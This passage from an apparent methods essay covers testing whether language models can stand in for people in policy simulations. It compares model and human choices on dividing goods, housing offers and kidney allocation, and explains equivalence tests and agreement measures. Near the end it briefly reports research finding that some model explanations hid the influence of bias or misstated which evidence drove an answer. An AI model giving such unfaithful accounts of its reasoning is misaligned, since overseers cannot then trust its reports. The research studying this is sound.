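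| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama3-70b | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

The models differ most from people in how often they choose equality, which people will sometimes give up a lot for. In the sixth problem, one division gives three people goods worth 45 each, and another gives them goods worth 48, 60 and 52. Everyone is better off under the unequal division, yet 32.6% of students chose the equal one and 28.1% the unequal one. GPT-4o chose the equal division once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. When a problem also included 5 units of money, 55% of students used it to make three people exactly equal, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's runs and none of Claude's.

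### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then had the models pick the fairest division from a short list. They used four of the students' problems and their own example. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of runs on every problem, and Claude did so in more than 70% on all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

One explanation is that choosing an equal division is much easier than finding one. With six goods and three people, each good can go to any of the three or be thrown away, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096, possible divisions. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models often hand out goods one at a time to people who value them highly. This tends to produce divisions that are envy-free or have a high total value, but rarely perfectly equal ones. A model that prefers equal divisions could therefore still fail to compose one. These models date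 from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at the search. That could change the divisions they compose without bringing their fairness preferences any closer to people's.

Hosseini and Khanna take the menu results as a sign that GPT-4o and Claude are closer to human preferences when they select a division than when they compose one. The two models do move in the right direction, since they now favour equality, but they overshoot. On the sixth problem, both picked the equal division more than 80% of the time, compared with 32.6% of students. The mismatch is larger on the fifth problem, where only 9.3% of students chose the equal division and half chose one that gives each person slightly more. The models most often arrived at that more popular division when they composed their own answers, but when given a menu, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal division in more than 80% of runs.

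The students never saw a menu, so these comparisons mix a difference between people and models with a difference between tasks. The menus also gave the models part of the answer. For the students' problems, Hosseini and Khanna built them from the divisions that students had chosen most often, which excluded thousands of options that hardly anyone would pick. About a quarter of the students' responses to the fifth problem matched none of the options on the menu. Researchers would need to have a new group of people choose from the menu to measure its effect.

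The better format depends on the decision being simulated. A tenant with an offer can only accept or refuse it, so a test with fixed options suits the city's waitlist. A housing officer who has to distribute ten flats among thirty families must devise a plan, and finding a good one is a difficult part of the job. If the simulated officer picks from five ready-made plans, the simulation leaves out the mistakes and shortcuts of real officers.

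### Matching the task step by step

After choosing a group of people and a type of decision, analysts can make the model's task as similar to the people's as possible. They should start with the exact words that people saw, including the instructions. Hosseini and Khanna adapted the original questionnaire but left out a sentence telling students that the recipients could not swap goods afterwards. Leaving it out could affect how often the model chooses equal shares. In the fifth problem, the three people who receive equal shares could all gain by trading, so an arbiter who expects them to trade has less reason to insist on equal shares. Nobody knows whether the sentence affected the students' answers, but keeping it in the prompt would have removed this possible difference between the two tasks.

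The model should also get the questions and options in the same order as the survey respondents, because order can change a model's answers even when it has no bearing on the decision. If the survey shuffled the options for each person, the analysts should shuffle them for each run.

Researchers can easily overlook people's memory of earlier questions. The economics students in Bonn answered all ten problems on one questionnaire, and the law students answered eight, while the models saw one problem at a time. A student who had just given equal shares to three people might do so again for consistency, or might decide that it was someone else's turn to benefit. Analysts can ask the model all the questions in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible, or they can compare its answers to separate prompts with each person's answer to the first question only. In games with several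 rounds, the model needs the same history of play that people had. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether such a history makes models behave more like people in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal.

The model and the human participants should have the same answer options, including "I don't know" if people could choose it. A strict answer format can also affect the decision. When Hosseini and Khanna required the models to give their divisions immediately in a fixed computer-readable format, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. Their usual method avoids this by letting the model answer freely, then using another prompt to extract the division it chose.

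The analysts also need a rule for answers they cannot classify. In the homelessness study, GPT-4 at first declined to choose, saying it was unqualified, and Pokharel and colleagues repeated the prompt until every model gave an answer they could classify. Repeating the prompt is reasonable if people also had to answer. If people could skip a question, repeating it only for the model removes a difference that the test should count.

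### Checking for familiar games

Even a perfectly matched task can mislead if the model's training data included the human results. The risk is greatest with standard games such as the dictator game, for which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that there is a large amount of human data. When a model matches people in a famous game, the tester cannot tell whether it predicted their choices or reproduced them from its training data. Models do not always match people in familiar games, however. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that language models divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and that these differences persist across model generations and prompting methods.

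This also complicates the homelessness results. The St. Louis questionnaires were confidential, but the ten household pairs had been public since 2022, so the models could have seen the pairs in training. Prior exposure could explain some of the models' resemblance to laypeople, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

The analysts can first give the model the task without the question and ask where it comes from and what most people chose. A correct answer shows that the study was in the model's training data, but a wrong answer doesn't rule that out. A better check is to change the numbers and the setting so that a remembered answer would no longer be right, then give the new version to both people and the model. If the model matches people on the famous version but not on the new one, it was probably relying on memory. Hosseini and Khanna made new versions of two of their problems,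 with larger inequalities, and the models still mostly chose something other than the equal division. However, they report only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether people would have reacted differently.

A model that predicts held-out answers from the game it was fitted to may still fail on a new game. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who has people's offers in a $20 dictator game and wants to predict how another group will play a new public-goods game. The researcher could fit a model to half of the offers and test it on the other half, but both halves come from the same game, so a good result is almost no evidence that the model will predict play in the public-goods game. The city has the same problem if it checks its model only on applicants who lived under the old waitlist rules. It should also survey some applicants about a rule that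 is new to them and to the model, such as one that allows three refusals instead of one, and check whether the model predicts their answers.

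## Comparing the choices

Once people and the model have answered the same questions, there are several ways to measure how close their answers are, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose again that 70% of tenants accept the city's offer, and that the analysts try four models on the same question.

| | Same majority as tenants | Gap in acceptance | Chance that two answers differ |
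|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | | | 42% |
| Model that always accepts | Yes | +30 points | 0% |
| Model that accepts in 45% of runs | No | −25 points | 49.5% |
| Model that accepts in 30% of runs | No | −40 points | 42% |
| Model that accepts in 70% of runs | Yes | 0 points | 42% |

### Majorities, shares, distances and spread

The simplest measure is agreement with the majority. The analysts ask K questions, count those on which the model's most common answer matches people's, and divide by K. This suits someone who only wants to know the typical choice, but it treats a majority of 51% like a majority of 99%. The model that always accepts therefore passes, while the model that accepts in 45% of runs fails, even though its acceptance rate is closer to the tenants'.

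The difference in shares is

d = p_M − p_H

where p_M is the share of runs in which the model accepts and p_H is the share of people who do. It shows how many acceptances the simulation will get wrong. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, however. If a model accepts 20 points too often when it plays families and 20 points too seldom when it plays single adults, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall gap is zero. Averaging the gaps without their signs avoids this.

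When there are more than two options, the analysts can compare whole distributions using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of people who choose option i and q_i is the model's share. Suppose 60% of tenants accept, 30% wait and 10% leave the list, while the model's shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 20 points. This is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. With only two options, the distance is the absolute difference between p_i and q_i for either option.

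Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used this distance in *SimBench*, which tests 45 language models on 20 sets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. In its basic form, their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

where "uniform" means that every option gets an equal share. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. For the 70/30 waitlist, the even split is 20 points from the tenants and the model that always accepts is 30 points away, so that model scores −50. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

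Hu and colleagues asked the chat models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. This tests how well a model can describe a group, not how much its own choices vary. A model could correctly state that 70% of tenants would accept, but still choose to accept in every run when it plays a tenant. The analysts could draw simulated choices from the stated percentages instead, but they would have to test those percentages against people's choices.

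The total variation distance ignores any order among the options. If tenants say how many years they would wait, an answer of 2 instead of 1 counts as much as an answer of 20 instead of 1. Chance also produces some distance between samples from the same population. Two random samples of 60 tenants from a population in which 60% accept will differ by about 7 points on average, so a model 7 points away from one such sample may match it as well as another sample of tenants would.

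Spread needs its own measure. One choice is the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ:

V = 1 − Σ p_i²

For the tenants this is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3², or 42%. The model that accepts in 30% of runs has the same spread but gets the majority choice wrong, so spread is only useful alongside the shares. Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. They traced the worse predictions to a loss of variety in the models' answers.

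When calculated over all tenants, these measures don't show whether the right ones are refusing. The analysts can check this by repeating the measures within groups, such as tenants with a damp flat and tenants with a tolerable one, but the results are less certain because each group contains fewer people.

### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

Suppose 36 of 60 applicants accept an offer, and the model accepts it in 45 of 60 runs. The acceptance rates are 60% and 75%. A standard test of the 15-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the rule that Ji and colleagues applied to GPT-3.5, the two sets of decisions count as consistent.

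But with few answers, even a large gap may not be statistically significant. If the analysts had asked only six applicants, four of whom accepted, and run the model only six times, a model that always accepts would have passed.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The analysts first fix a limit, δ, for the largest difference they can tolerate. They then need enough evidence to rule out a difference of δ or more in either direction, which they do with two one-sided tests. In practice, they can calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −δ and δ:

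d ± 1.645 × SE, where SE = √(p_H(1 − p_H)/n_H + p_M(1 − p_M)/n_M)

The interval's confidence level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% risk of error. In the example, n_H and n_M are both 60 and the standard error, SE, is 8.4 points. The interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the model fails the test if the limit is 10 points.

The model fails here because the analysts have too little data to call it equivalent. The true gap could still be under 10 points, since the interval includes smaller gaps. If 600 people accepted 60% of the time and the model accepted in 62% of 600 runs, the interval would run from about −3 to 7 points and the model would pass. With 6,000 of each and a gap of 3 points, the difference would be statistically significant, but the model would still pass because the gap is too small to matter.

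Adding runs helps only up to a point. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that the smallest limit a model can meet is 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. When 36 of 60 people accept, that is 10.4 points, so a model that accepted in exactly 60% of a million runs would still fail a test with a 10-point limit.

Adding runs makes the estimate of the model's choices more precise but provides no information about applicants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as separate people makes the intervals too narrow. Too few runs can also hide a real difference. If the model in the example accepted in 75% of 6,000 runs instead of 60 runs, the p-value would fall below 0.02.

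*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that calculating the human survey's sample size from a model's answers gives far too small a sample, because models' answers vary less than people's.

### Choosing the limit

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the limit. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a typical limit of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With that limit and an acceptance rate near 60%, even a perfectly accurate model could not pass unless the test included about 6,500 people.

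*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on using language models to label data alongside people, bases the limit on how much the human labellers differ from one another. This keeps the standard realistic, but it allows a model larger errors when people disagree more. A city that surveyed a very divided group could get a limit too loose for its purpose.

For a policy simulation, it makes more sense to base the limit on the decision the city has to make. Filling 700 flats takes 1,000 offers if 70% of applicants accept and about 1,167 if 60% do. If an extra 167 offers would change which waitlist rule the city prefers, a 10-point limit is too wide. The analysts should set the limit before they see the model's answers, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the model meets.

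A stand-in should also fail if it performs better than the people it represents. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for models that label data, simulated a model that was better than human labellers. The model passed a test of whether it was at least about as good as the labellers 98.4% of the time, but passed a test of whether it was equivalent to them only 3% of the time. A public body choosing a model to allocate resources might reasonably prefer the first kind of test, but analysts who need simulated applicants should use the equivalence test.

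### Passing by predicting no change

A model can pass an equivalence test without responding to a rule change if analysts compare effects instead of levels. A level is how often people make a choice under one rule, and an effect is how much that changes when the rule changes. Suppose a new penalty for refusing flats raises acceptance by 3 percentage points. A model whose answers don't change is only 3 points off, so with a large enough human sample it passes a test with a 10-point limit.

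Shao and colleagues found that this matters when they re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments in the United States. They used a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, a common benchmark for a small effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 predicted something real, since a model that did not respond to the experiments would be expected to get only about 1.6 such passes.

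They also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how widely others supported action on climate change. The model passed three of the four equivalence tests on what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. On a measure of what people believed about others' views, the message shifted people's answers by 0.351 standard deviations and the model's by only 0.065. So for the housing waitlist, the analysts should calculate in advance whether a model whose choices did not change under the new rule would pass. If it would, they need either a tighter limit, which may require a larger human sample, or a rule change with a bigger effect on people.

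### When a model predicts people better than people do

A model can agree with individual people more often than they agree with one another. If a share p of people choose an option and the model chooses it in a share q of runs, the chance that a random person and a random run agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 0.7, this comes to 0.3 + 0.4q. Agreement rises with q. It matches the 58% agreement between two random tenants when q is 0.7 and reaches 70% when the model always accepts, so a model whose answers never vary predicts individuals best.

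This arithmetic helps to explain a result about life preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to read pairs of invented life stories and choose the life they would rather have. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else. The main analysis covered 2,907 people and nearly 30,000 choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

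Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it could reason first. Abdel Haq and colleagues report these results as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36. Since each story was about equally likely to be chosen, a correlation of r corresponds to agreement of (1 + r)/2.

The researchers warn against concluding that the model knows people's preferences better than people do. To find out why it scored so well, they showed many participants one of their earlier pairs again about four weeks later. People made the same choice 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice 92% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it.

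Abdel Haq and colleagues then used a simple model to separate inconsistency from real disagreement. It assumes that a respondent answers at random with probability ν and otherwise follows a fixed preference, so the correlation between a respondent's two answers is (1 − ν)². For people, the correlation was 0.489, which puts ν at about 30%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6% with it.

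With random answers removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the same life in a pair. Including random answers lowers this to about 71%. A perfectly consistent model that always chose the life most people preferred would agree with a randomly chosen person about 71% of the time, and GPT-5.4 came fairly close. The estimates imply that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with reasoning, and guessed in the rest. These figures have standard errors of about 12 points, so the true rates could be 100% or considerably lower.

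Raw agreement can be misleading. The older GPT-4o agreed with people about 64% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4, but it worked out the majority's preference an estimated 87% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 without reasoning. GPT-4o agreed less often because it gave more random answers, with ν at 23%, but its consistency was closer to people's than GPT-5.4's was.

The study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can identify which of two lives most Americans would prefer. The model probably wasn't recalling the human results, because it made its choices before they were published. But Abdel Haq and colleagues did not set out to test whether the model's answers were distributed like people's, and the members of a simulated population built from its runs would disagree with each other far less than real people do.

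They also found that a model can agree more with individuals while matching their trade-offs less closely. They estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, and made the same estimate from the model's choices. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued longer life 44% more than people did, a gap that could be due to chance. With reasoning, its agreement with individuals improved, but it valued longer life 126% more than people did, a clear difference. A housing simulation depends on similar trade-offs, such as how many extra months a tenant will wait for a lower rent. Analysts who chose the reasoning version for its higher agreement could predict less accurately how tenants respond to a longer queue.

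Results for classic economic games need the same care. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared chatbots with people in games such as the dictator game. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that, on average across the games, a random chatbot answer was more common among people than a random human answer was. A chatbot can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. If 50%, 30% and 20% of people choose the three options in a game, a random human answer matches 38% of people's choices on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while a chatbot that always picks the most common option matches 50%.

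The chatbots' answers varied much less than people's and usually formed a single peak. People's answers often formed several, which suggests that different groups of people played in different ways. An article by Wadley for the University of Michigan lists policymaking among the tasks in which the chatbots' narrow range is a limitation.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) applied several of these comparisons to a scarce public resource in *Who Gets the Kidney?* In each question, two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who does not get it will probably die within a year. The model chooses who gets the kidney, so the results are more relevant to simulated officials than to simulated tenants.

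The main experiment used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants. The patients differed in age, drinking before their diagnosis and number of dependents. Each model answered all 14 questions in the original order, with its earlier answers still visible. It completed this session 60 times, for a total of 840 answers per model.

Across the 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. For the eight models in this comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2% (2 of 840 answers) for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

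These percentages measure how much each model's choices varied, not how often it disagreed with people. For seven of the eight models, the detailed results match the reported percentages only if "less popular" means less popular with that model. A model could therefore score close to zero while always choosing the patient most people rejected. In one pair, both patients were 32, but one had one dependent and one drink a day, while the other had two dependents and two drinks a day. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the lighter drinker in every session, while GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B always chose the patient with more dependents. Pooling these four models would produce an even split, but only because of which models were included.

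When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people's choices less reliably when only the number of dependents differed. People favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the one with fewer.

### Trade-offs and contested cases

A second experiment tested how people and models combine several considerations. It used eight patient profiles, one for every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy), and health (good or skin cancer in remission), which gives 28 possible pairs. Dickerson and colleagues compared the choices of 289 people with those each model made in 30 sessions, and ranked the profiles by how often each was chosen.

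People and models ranked the same two profiles highest and the same two lowest. They differed more in the middle, where a patient's advantage on one attribute had to make up for a disadvantage on another. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but many of the models did the opposite.

Some models also let one attribute override all the others. The two DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently favoured the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. For these models, other attributes mattered only when the patients were the same on the overriding one. People were more flexible. They usually favoured younger patients but might choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had cancer.

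Testing one attribute at a time would not have revealed this. A model that always puts age first and a person who weighs age against health will both choose the younger of two otherwise identical patients. Similarly, a simulated tenant who always takes the lowest rent could look normal when two flats differ only in rent, but would also accept a two-hour commute to save a few dollars. The analysts therefore need questions that require trade-offs between rent, location, quality and waiting time.

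In a third experiment, Dickerson and colleagues compared clear cases with contested ones, using answers from 150 people and 30 answers per model to each question. In the clear cases, one patient was better on every attribute that differed, and typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, as did the models. But in several contested cases, most models favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained and to how much a patient could work after the transplant, while people cared more about time on the waiting list and obesity.

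An overall score for agreement with the majority depends on the mix of clear and contested cases. If a model matches the majority in every clear case and in 3 out of 10 contested ones, it scores 93% when a tenth of the test cases are contested and 65% when half are. It is best to report agreement on clear and contested cases separately, then weight the two scores by how often each kind of case will arise in the simulation.

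### Flipping a coin

Dickerson and colleagues returned to the 14 pairs and added the option "Flip a coin" to see whether models, like people, sometimes decline to choose between two patients. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did.

Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", but the models still seldom chose them, so the wording did not explain the difference. Fine-tuning on people's decisions made some models use the coin more, but often in different cases from people. In a later study, covered in the next section, however, models preferred a lottery.

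A simulation that leaves out indecision omits a real outcome. A housing officer who cannot choose between two families may ask for more documents, consult a colleague or leave the flat empty for another week. If the simulated officer always picks a family at once, the simulation will understate delays. Removing the undecided option from the human survey would make the two sets of answers easier to compare, but it would hide this problem.

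Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, left most of the models' usable answers to the original two-option questions unanimous or nearly so. Dickerson and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in the main experiments and also tried 0 and 2. At 2, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their text was gibberish too. There is no reason to expect more random word choices to reproduce the particular disagreements among people.

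### Whether one model should vary like a population

One objection to comparing the spread of 60 sessions with the spread of many people is that the sessions all come from one model. Nobody would expect one person asked the same question 60 times to give the full range of a population's answers, so by this argument the models' consistency is no more a fault than a person's would be.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a deployed model's answers match the distribution of people's answers, because many users may put similar questions to the same system. They say this does not mean treating the model as a population. They add that the models' randomness does not resemble the differences between people. Showing a model 20 of a person's earlier decisions also did little to help it predict that person's other decisions.

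The reply is convincing for policy simulations, perhaps more so than for the advisory systems that Dickerson and colleagues mainly have in mind. If the city's analysts use 1,000 runs to represent 1,000 tenants, they are treating the model as a population, whether or not that is justified, and the lack of variation in its choices becomes an error in the simulation.

The objection also doesn't fully explain the models' consistency. In the life-preferences study, a person who saw the same pair twice made the same choice 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so more than 90% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because people had four weeks to forget a long story, and they might be more consistent in choices about kidneys. But at least in that task, the model's choices varied less than a single person's, let alone a population's.

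The objection does hold against someone who uses a model only to find the typical choice. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* distinguishes this use from treating a model's answers as random draws from a population, and from treating the model as a collection of identities that prompts can bring out. The analysts should decide which use they intend before testing. If they want the typical choice, agreement with the majority may be enough. If each run represents a random tenant, the model also has to match the share of people who make each choice and the spread of their answers. If each run represents a particular kind of tenant, the model has to match these within each group, and the differences between tenants have to come from the personas.

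## Comparing the reasons given

One tenant may refuse a flat because the commute is too long. Another may be content with the same flat but refuse it because they expect a better offer next time. If the city starts penalising refusals, the second tenant will probably begin to accept and the first may not. A model that refuses as often as tenants do, but always in the hope of a better offer, will match them under the current rule and overstate the effect of the penalty. Comparing the model's reasons with tenants' reasons can reveal this problem before the rule changes. When a model's choices already differ from people's, the comparison can also help show where the disagreement starts.

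A tester can ask whether a model's rationale sounds human, whether it cites the considerations people cite, and whether those considerations drove the choice. The answers can differ, because a model might refuse a flat by complaining about damp, as many tenants would, in a convincingly weary tone, but refuse just as often when the flat is dry. Sounding human matters least for a policy simulation. Rationality ratings, like those in *SRAP-Agent*, don't answer any of these three questions.

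### What people cite

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donor kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, described by their expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The study did not test a language model, but the interviews give a good idea of what a model's reasons would have to resemble.

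In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One chose A because A had waited longer. Another thought that ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. If we compared only their choices, these two participants would seem to agree, but if A had joined the waiting list last month, only the first would have lost their reason for choosing A.

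People also gave different reasons for caring about the same fact. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some thought about the years already spent on dialysis, and others felt that whoever had queued longest should go first. Several considered the wait only when it approached five years, because the interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Similarly, some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

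Participants also disagreed about whether and how a patient's lifestyle should matter. Some asked whether a patient who drank or smoked would look after the new kidney, some held patients accountable for what they had already done, and others thought past habits should not count at all. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common each reason is, but their answers would be a useful starting point for a larger survey.

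### Agreement on responsibility, disagreement on the kidney

Models and people differ on backward-looking reasons. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 language models. They tested seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. All three researchers had also worked on the earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues. This time they reused vignettes for which Chan and colleagues had already published human answers.

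Two patients, A and B, need the same kidney. B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and A does not. In the first set of vignettes, A receives the kidney because of B's behaviour, and respondents rate B's responsibility from 1 to 5.

| B is responsible for | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
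| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not being selected | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the average for the harmful behaviour was 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. The models also responded much as people did when B had given up the behaviour after the diagnosis. Ratings of responsibility for not being selected fell by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

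In the second set of vignettes, respondents chose who should get the kidney or left it to a lottery. B had now stopped the behaviour, and a doctor expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2% of the time, which leaves about 29% for the lottery. The models chose the lottery 82.6% of the time overall. Models with extended reasoning chose A in 9.4% of their answers, while the other models chose A in 24.7%. The models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide based on B's behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9.

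Models and people agree less about responsibility in these vignettes. On the seven-point scale, models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 on average, while people rated it at 5.17. Most of this difference arose because models excused B when B could not have known about the risk, while people rated informed and uninformed patients almost the same. When B had known the risk, the models' average was 5.07, close to the human one, yet they still chose A only 24.2% of the time. So a difference over responsibility cannot explain most of the gap in allocation. Responsibility did influence the models' decisions somewhat, though, because they chose A only 7.5% of the time when B could not have known.

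The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never used the lottery. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in roughly 20% of its answers, while hardly any people chose B. The format also affected the results. Each model answered many vignettes in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. When Hosseini and colleagues asked every question separately, the share of lotteries fell from 83% to 64%, still more than twice the human share.

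Extended reasoning brought the models closer to people on responsibility but not on allocation. Across the seven models that could run with or without it, extended reasoning raised the average rating of B's responsibility for not being selected by 0.56 points and the share of lotteries from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judgment and consequence. But the change in allocation came mainly from two models. The share of decisions in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so they had little room to move further from people.

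To find out why the models preferred a lottery, the researchers collected 450 more answers, with reasoning, from five models. Three exposed their intermediate steps, but the two OpenAI models did not, so they wrote an explanation before answering. In 279 cases a model rated B highly responsible and chose the lottery anyway, and in 97% of those the text both acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness or equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate refusal to let responsibility decide who gets the kidney.

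The texts are good evidence of which considerations the models cite, but weaker evidence of what drove the choice. The researchers recognise that it is hard to defend a lottery without mentioning fairness, and they sorted the texts mainly by keyword search. A model that had learned in training to avoid anything resembling discrimination might choose the lottery for that reason and write much the same explanation.

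A city could run into the same problem with simulated housing officers. Suppose an applicant lost their last flat after gambling away the rent. The simulated officer might agree with real officers that the applicant was responsible, but still give the applicant an equal chance of a flat when real officers would not. Analysts who tested only the question about responsibility would miss this difference.

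### Why models rarely flipped a coin before

Dickerson and colleagues found that models seldom chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the patients being compared. The earlier pairs differed in attributes such as age and number of dependents, which many people accept as grounds for choosing. In the new vignettes, the only difference is patient B's past behaviour, which most of the models avoid using.

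The wording of the third option does not seem to explain why the models chose it so often. In a further test with five models, it attracted 79.3% of answers when worded as "decide randomly", 77.8% as "leave it to chance" and 73.5% as "flip a coin". Its share fell to 59.1% as "decline to choose", which suggests that the models were selecting an equal chance for both patients rather than just avoiding the question.

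The results on drinking complicate this account. When the patients in the earlier study differed only in how much they drank, the models generally chose the lighter drinker, although a coin flip wasn't an option in that version. Perhaps they did so because heavy drinking suggested a smaller benefit from the transplant, a possibility that the doctor's assurance rules out in the newer vignettes. If so, drinking counted in the models' choices as a sign of how much a patient would benefit, but not as past conduct that made the patient less deserving.

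Results from a vignette about hip replacement fit this explanation. Smoking raises the risk of infection and poor healing after the surgery but does not cause the hip problem. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had always chosen the lottery for kidneys, but it gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of its answers. Only a few models shifted like this, and the overall difference between the medical settings was not statistically significant. The two kidney studies also used mostly different models. A direct test would ask the same models to choose between two patients who differ only in drinking, with and without the doctor's assurance, and offer a coin flip both times.

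### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

In the kidney vignettes, the models said it was unfair to penalise B and did not penalise B, so their choices at least matched their reasons. But models can also describe how a type of person behaves and then play that person differently. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this with a trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* The first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

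The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 how traits such as age, education and political views affect people's trust in others. Each model then played the first player as 50 different personas. For each trait, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order the model had predicted with the order of the average amounts its personas sent. When the question about trust included the rules of the game, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.50 for the larger Llama model and 0.40 for the other two. Without the rules, it was 0.49 for the larger Llama model and 0.80 for the other two.

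Reminding a model of its own beliefs before it played had mixed results. The correlation rose to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and 1.00 for the smaller one, but dropped to almost zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied a slightly altered set of beliefs, all three models followed it poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. This would be a problem for a city that found in its records that older tenants refuse more often and tried to add that to the prompt. In a version with several rounds, the models' predictions of their own moves also tended to be less accurate the further ahead they went.

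These correlations are rough. With only fifty personas, some groups contain few people, and a trait with only two values, such as US citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. Mannekote and colleagues also suggest that models with extended reasoning might be more consistent than the older models they tested. Still, the results suggest that a model that describes groups well, which is what *SimBench* tests, may not match those descriptions when it plays individual members, so the analysts need to run the simulation and compare.

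### Whether stated reasons drive a model's choices

A model's explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, which researchers can test by changing the case. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) uses another model to edit considerations in the question, finds which edits change the answer, and compares those considerations with the ones the explanation implies were influential. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

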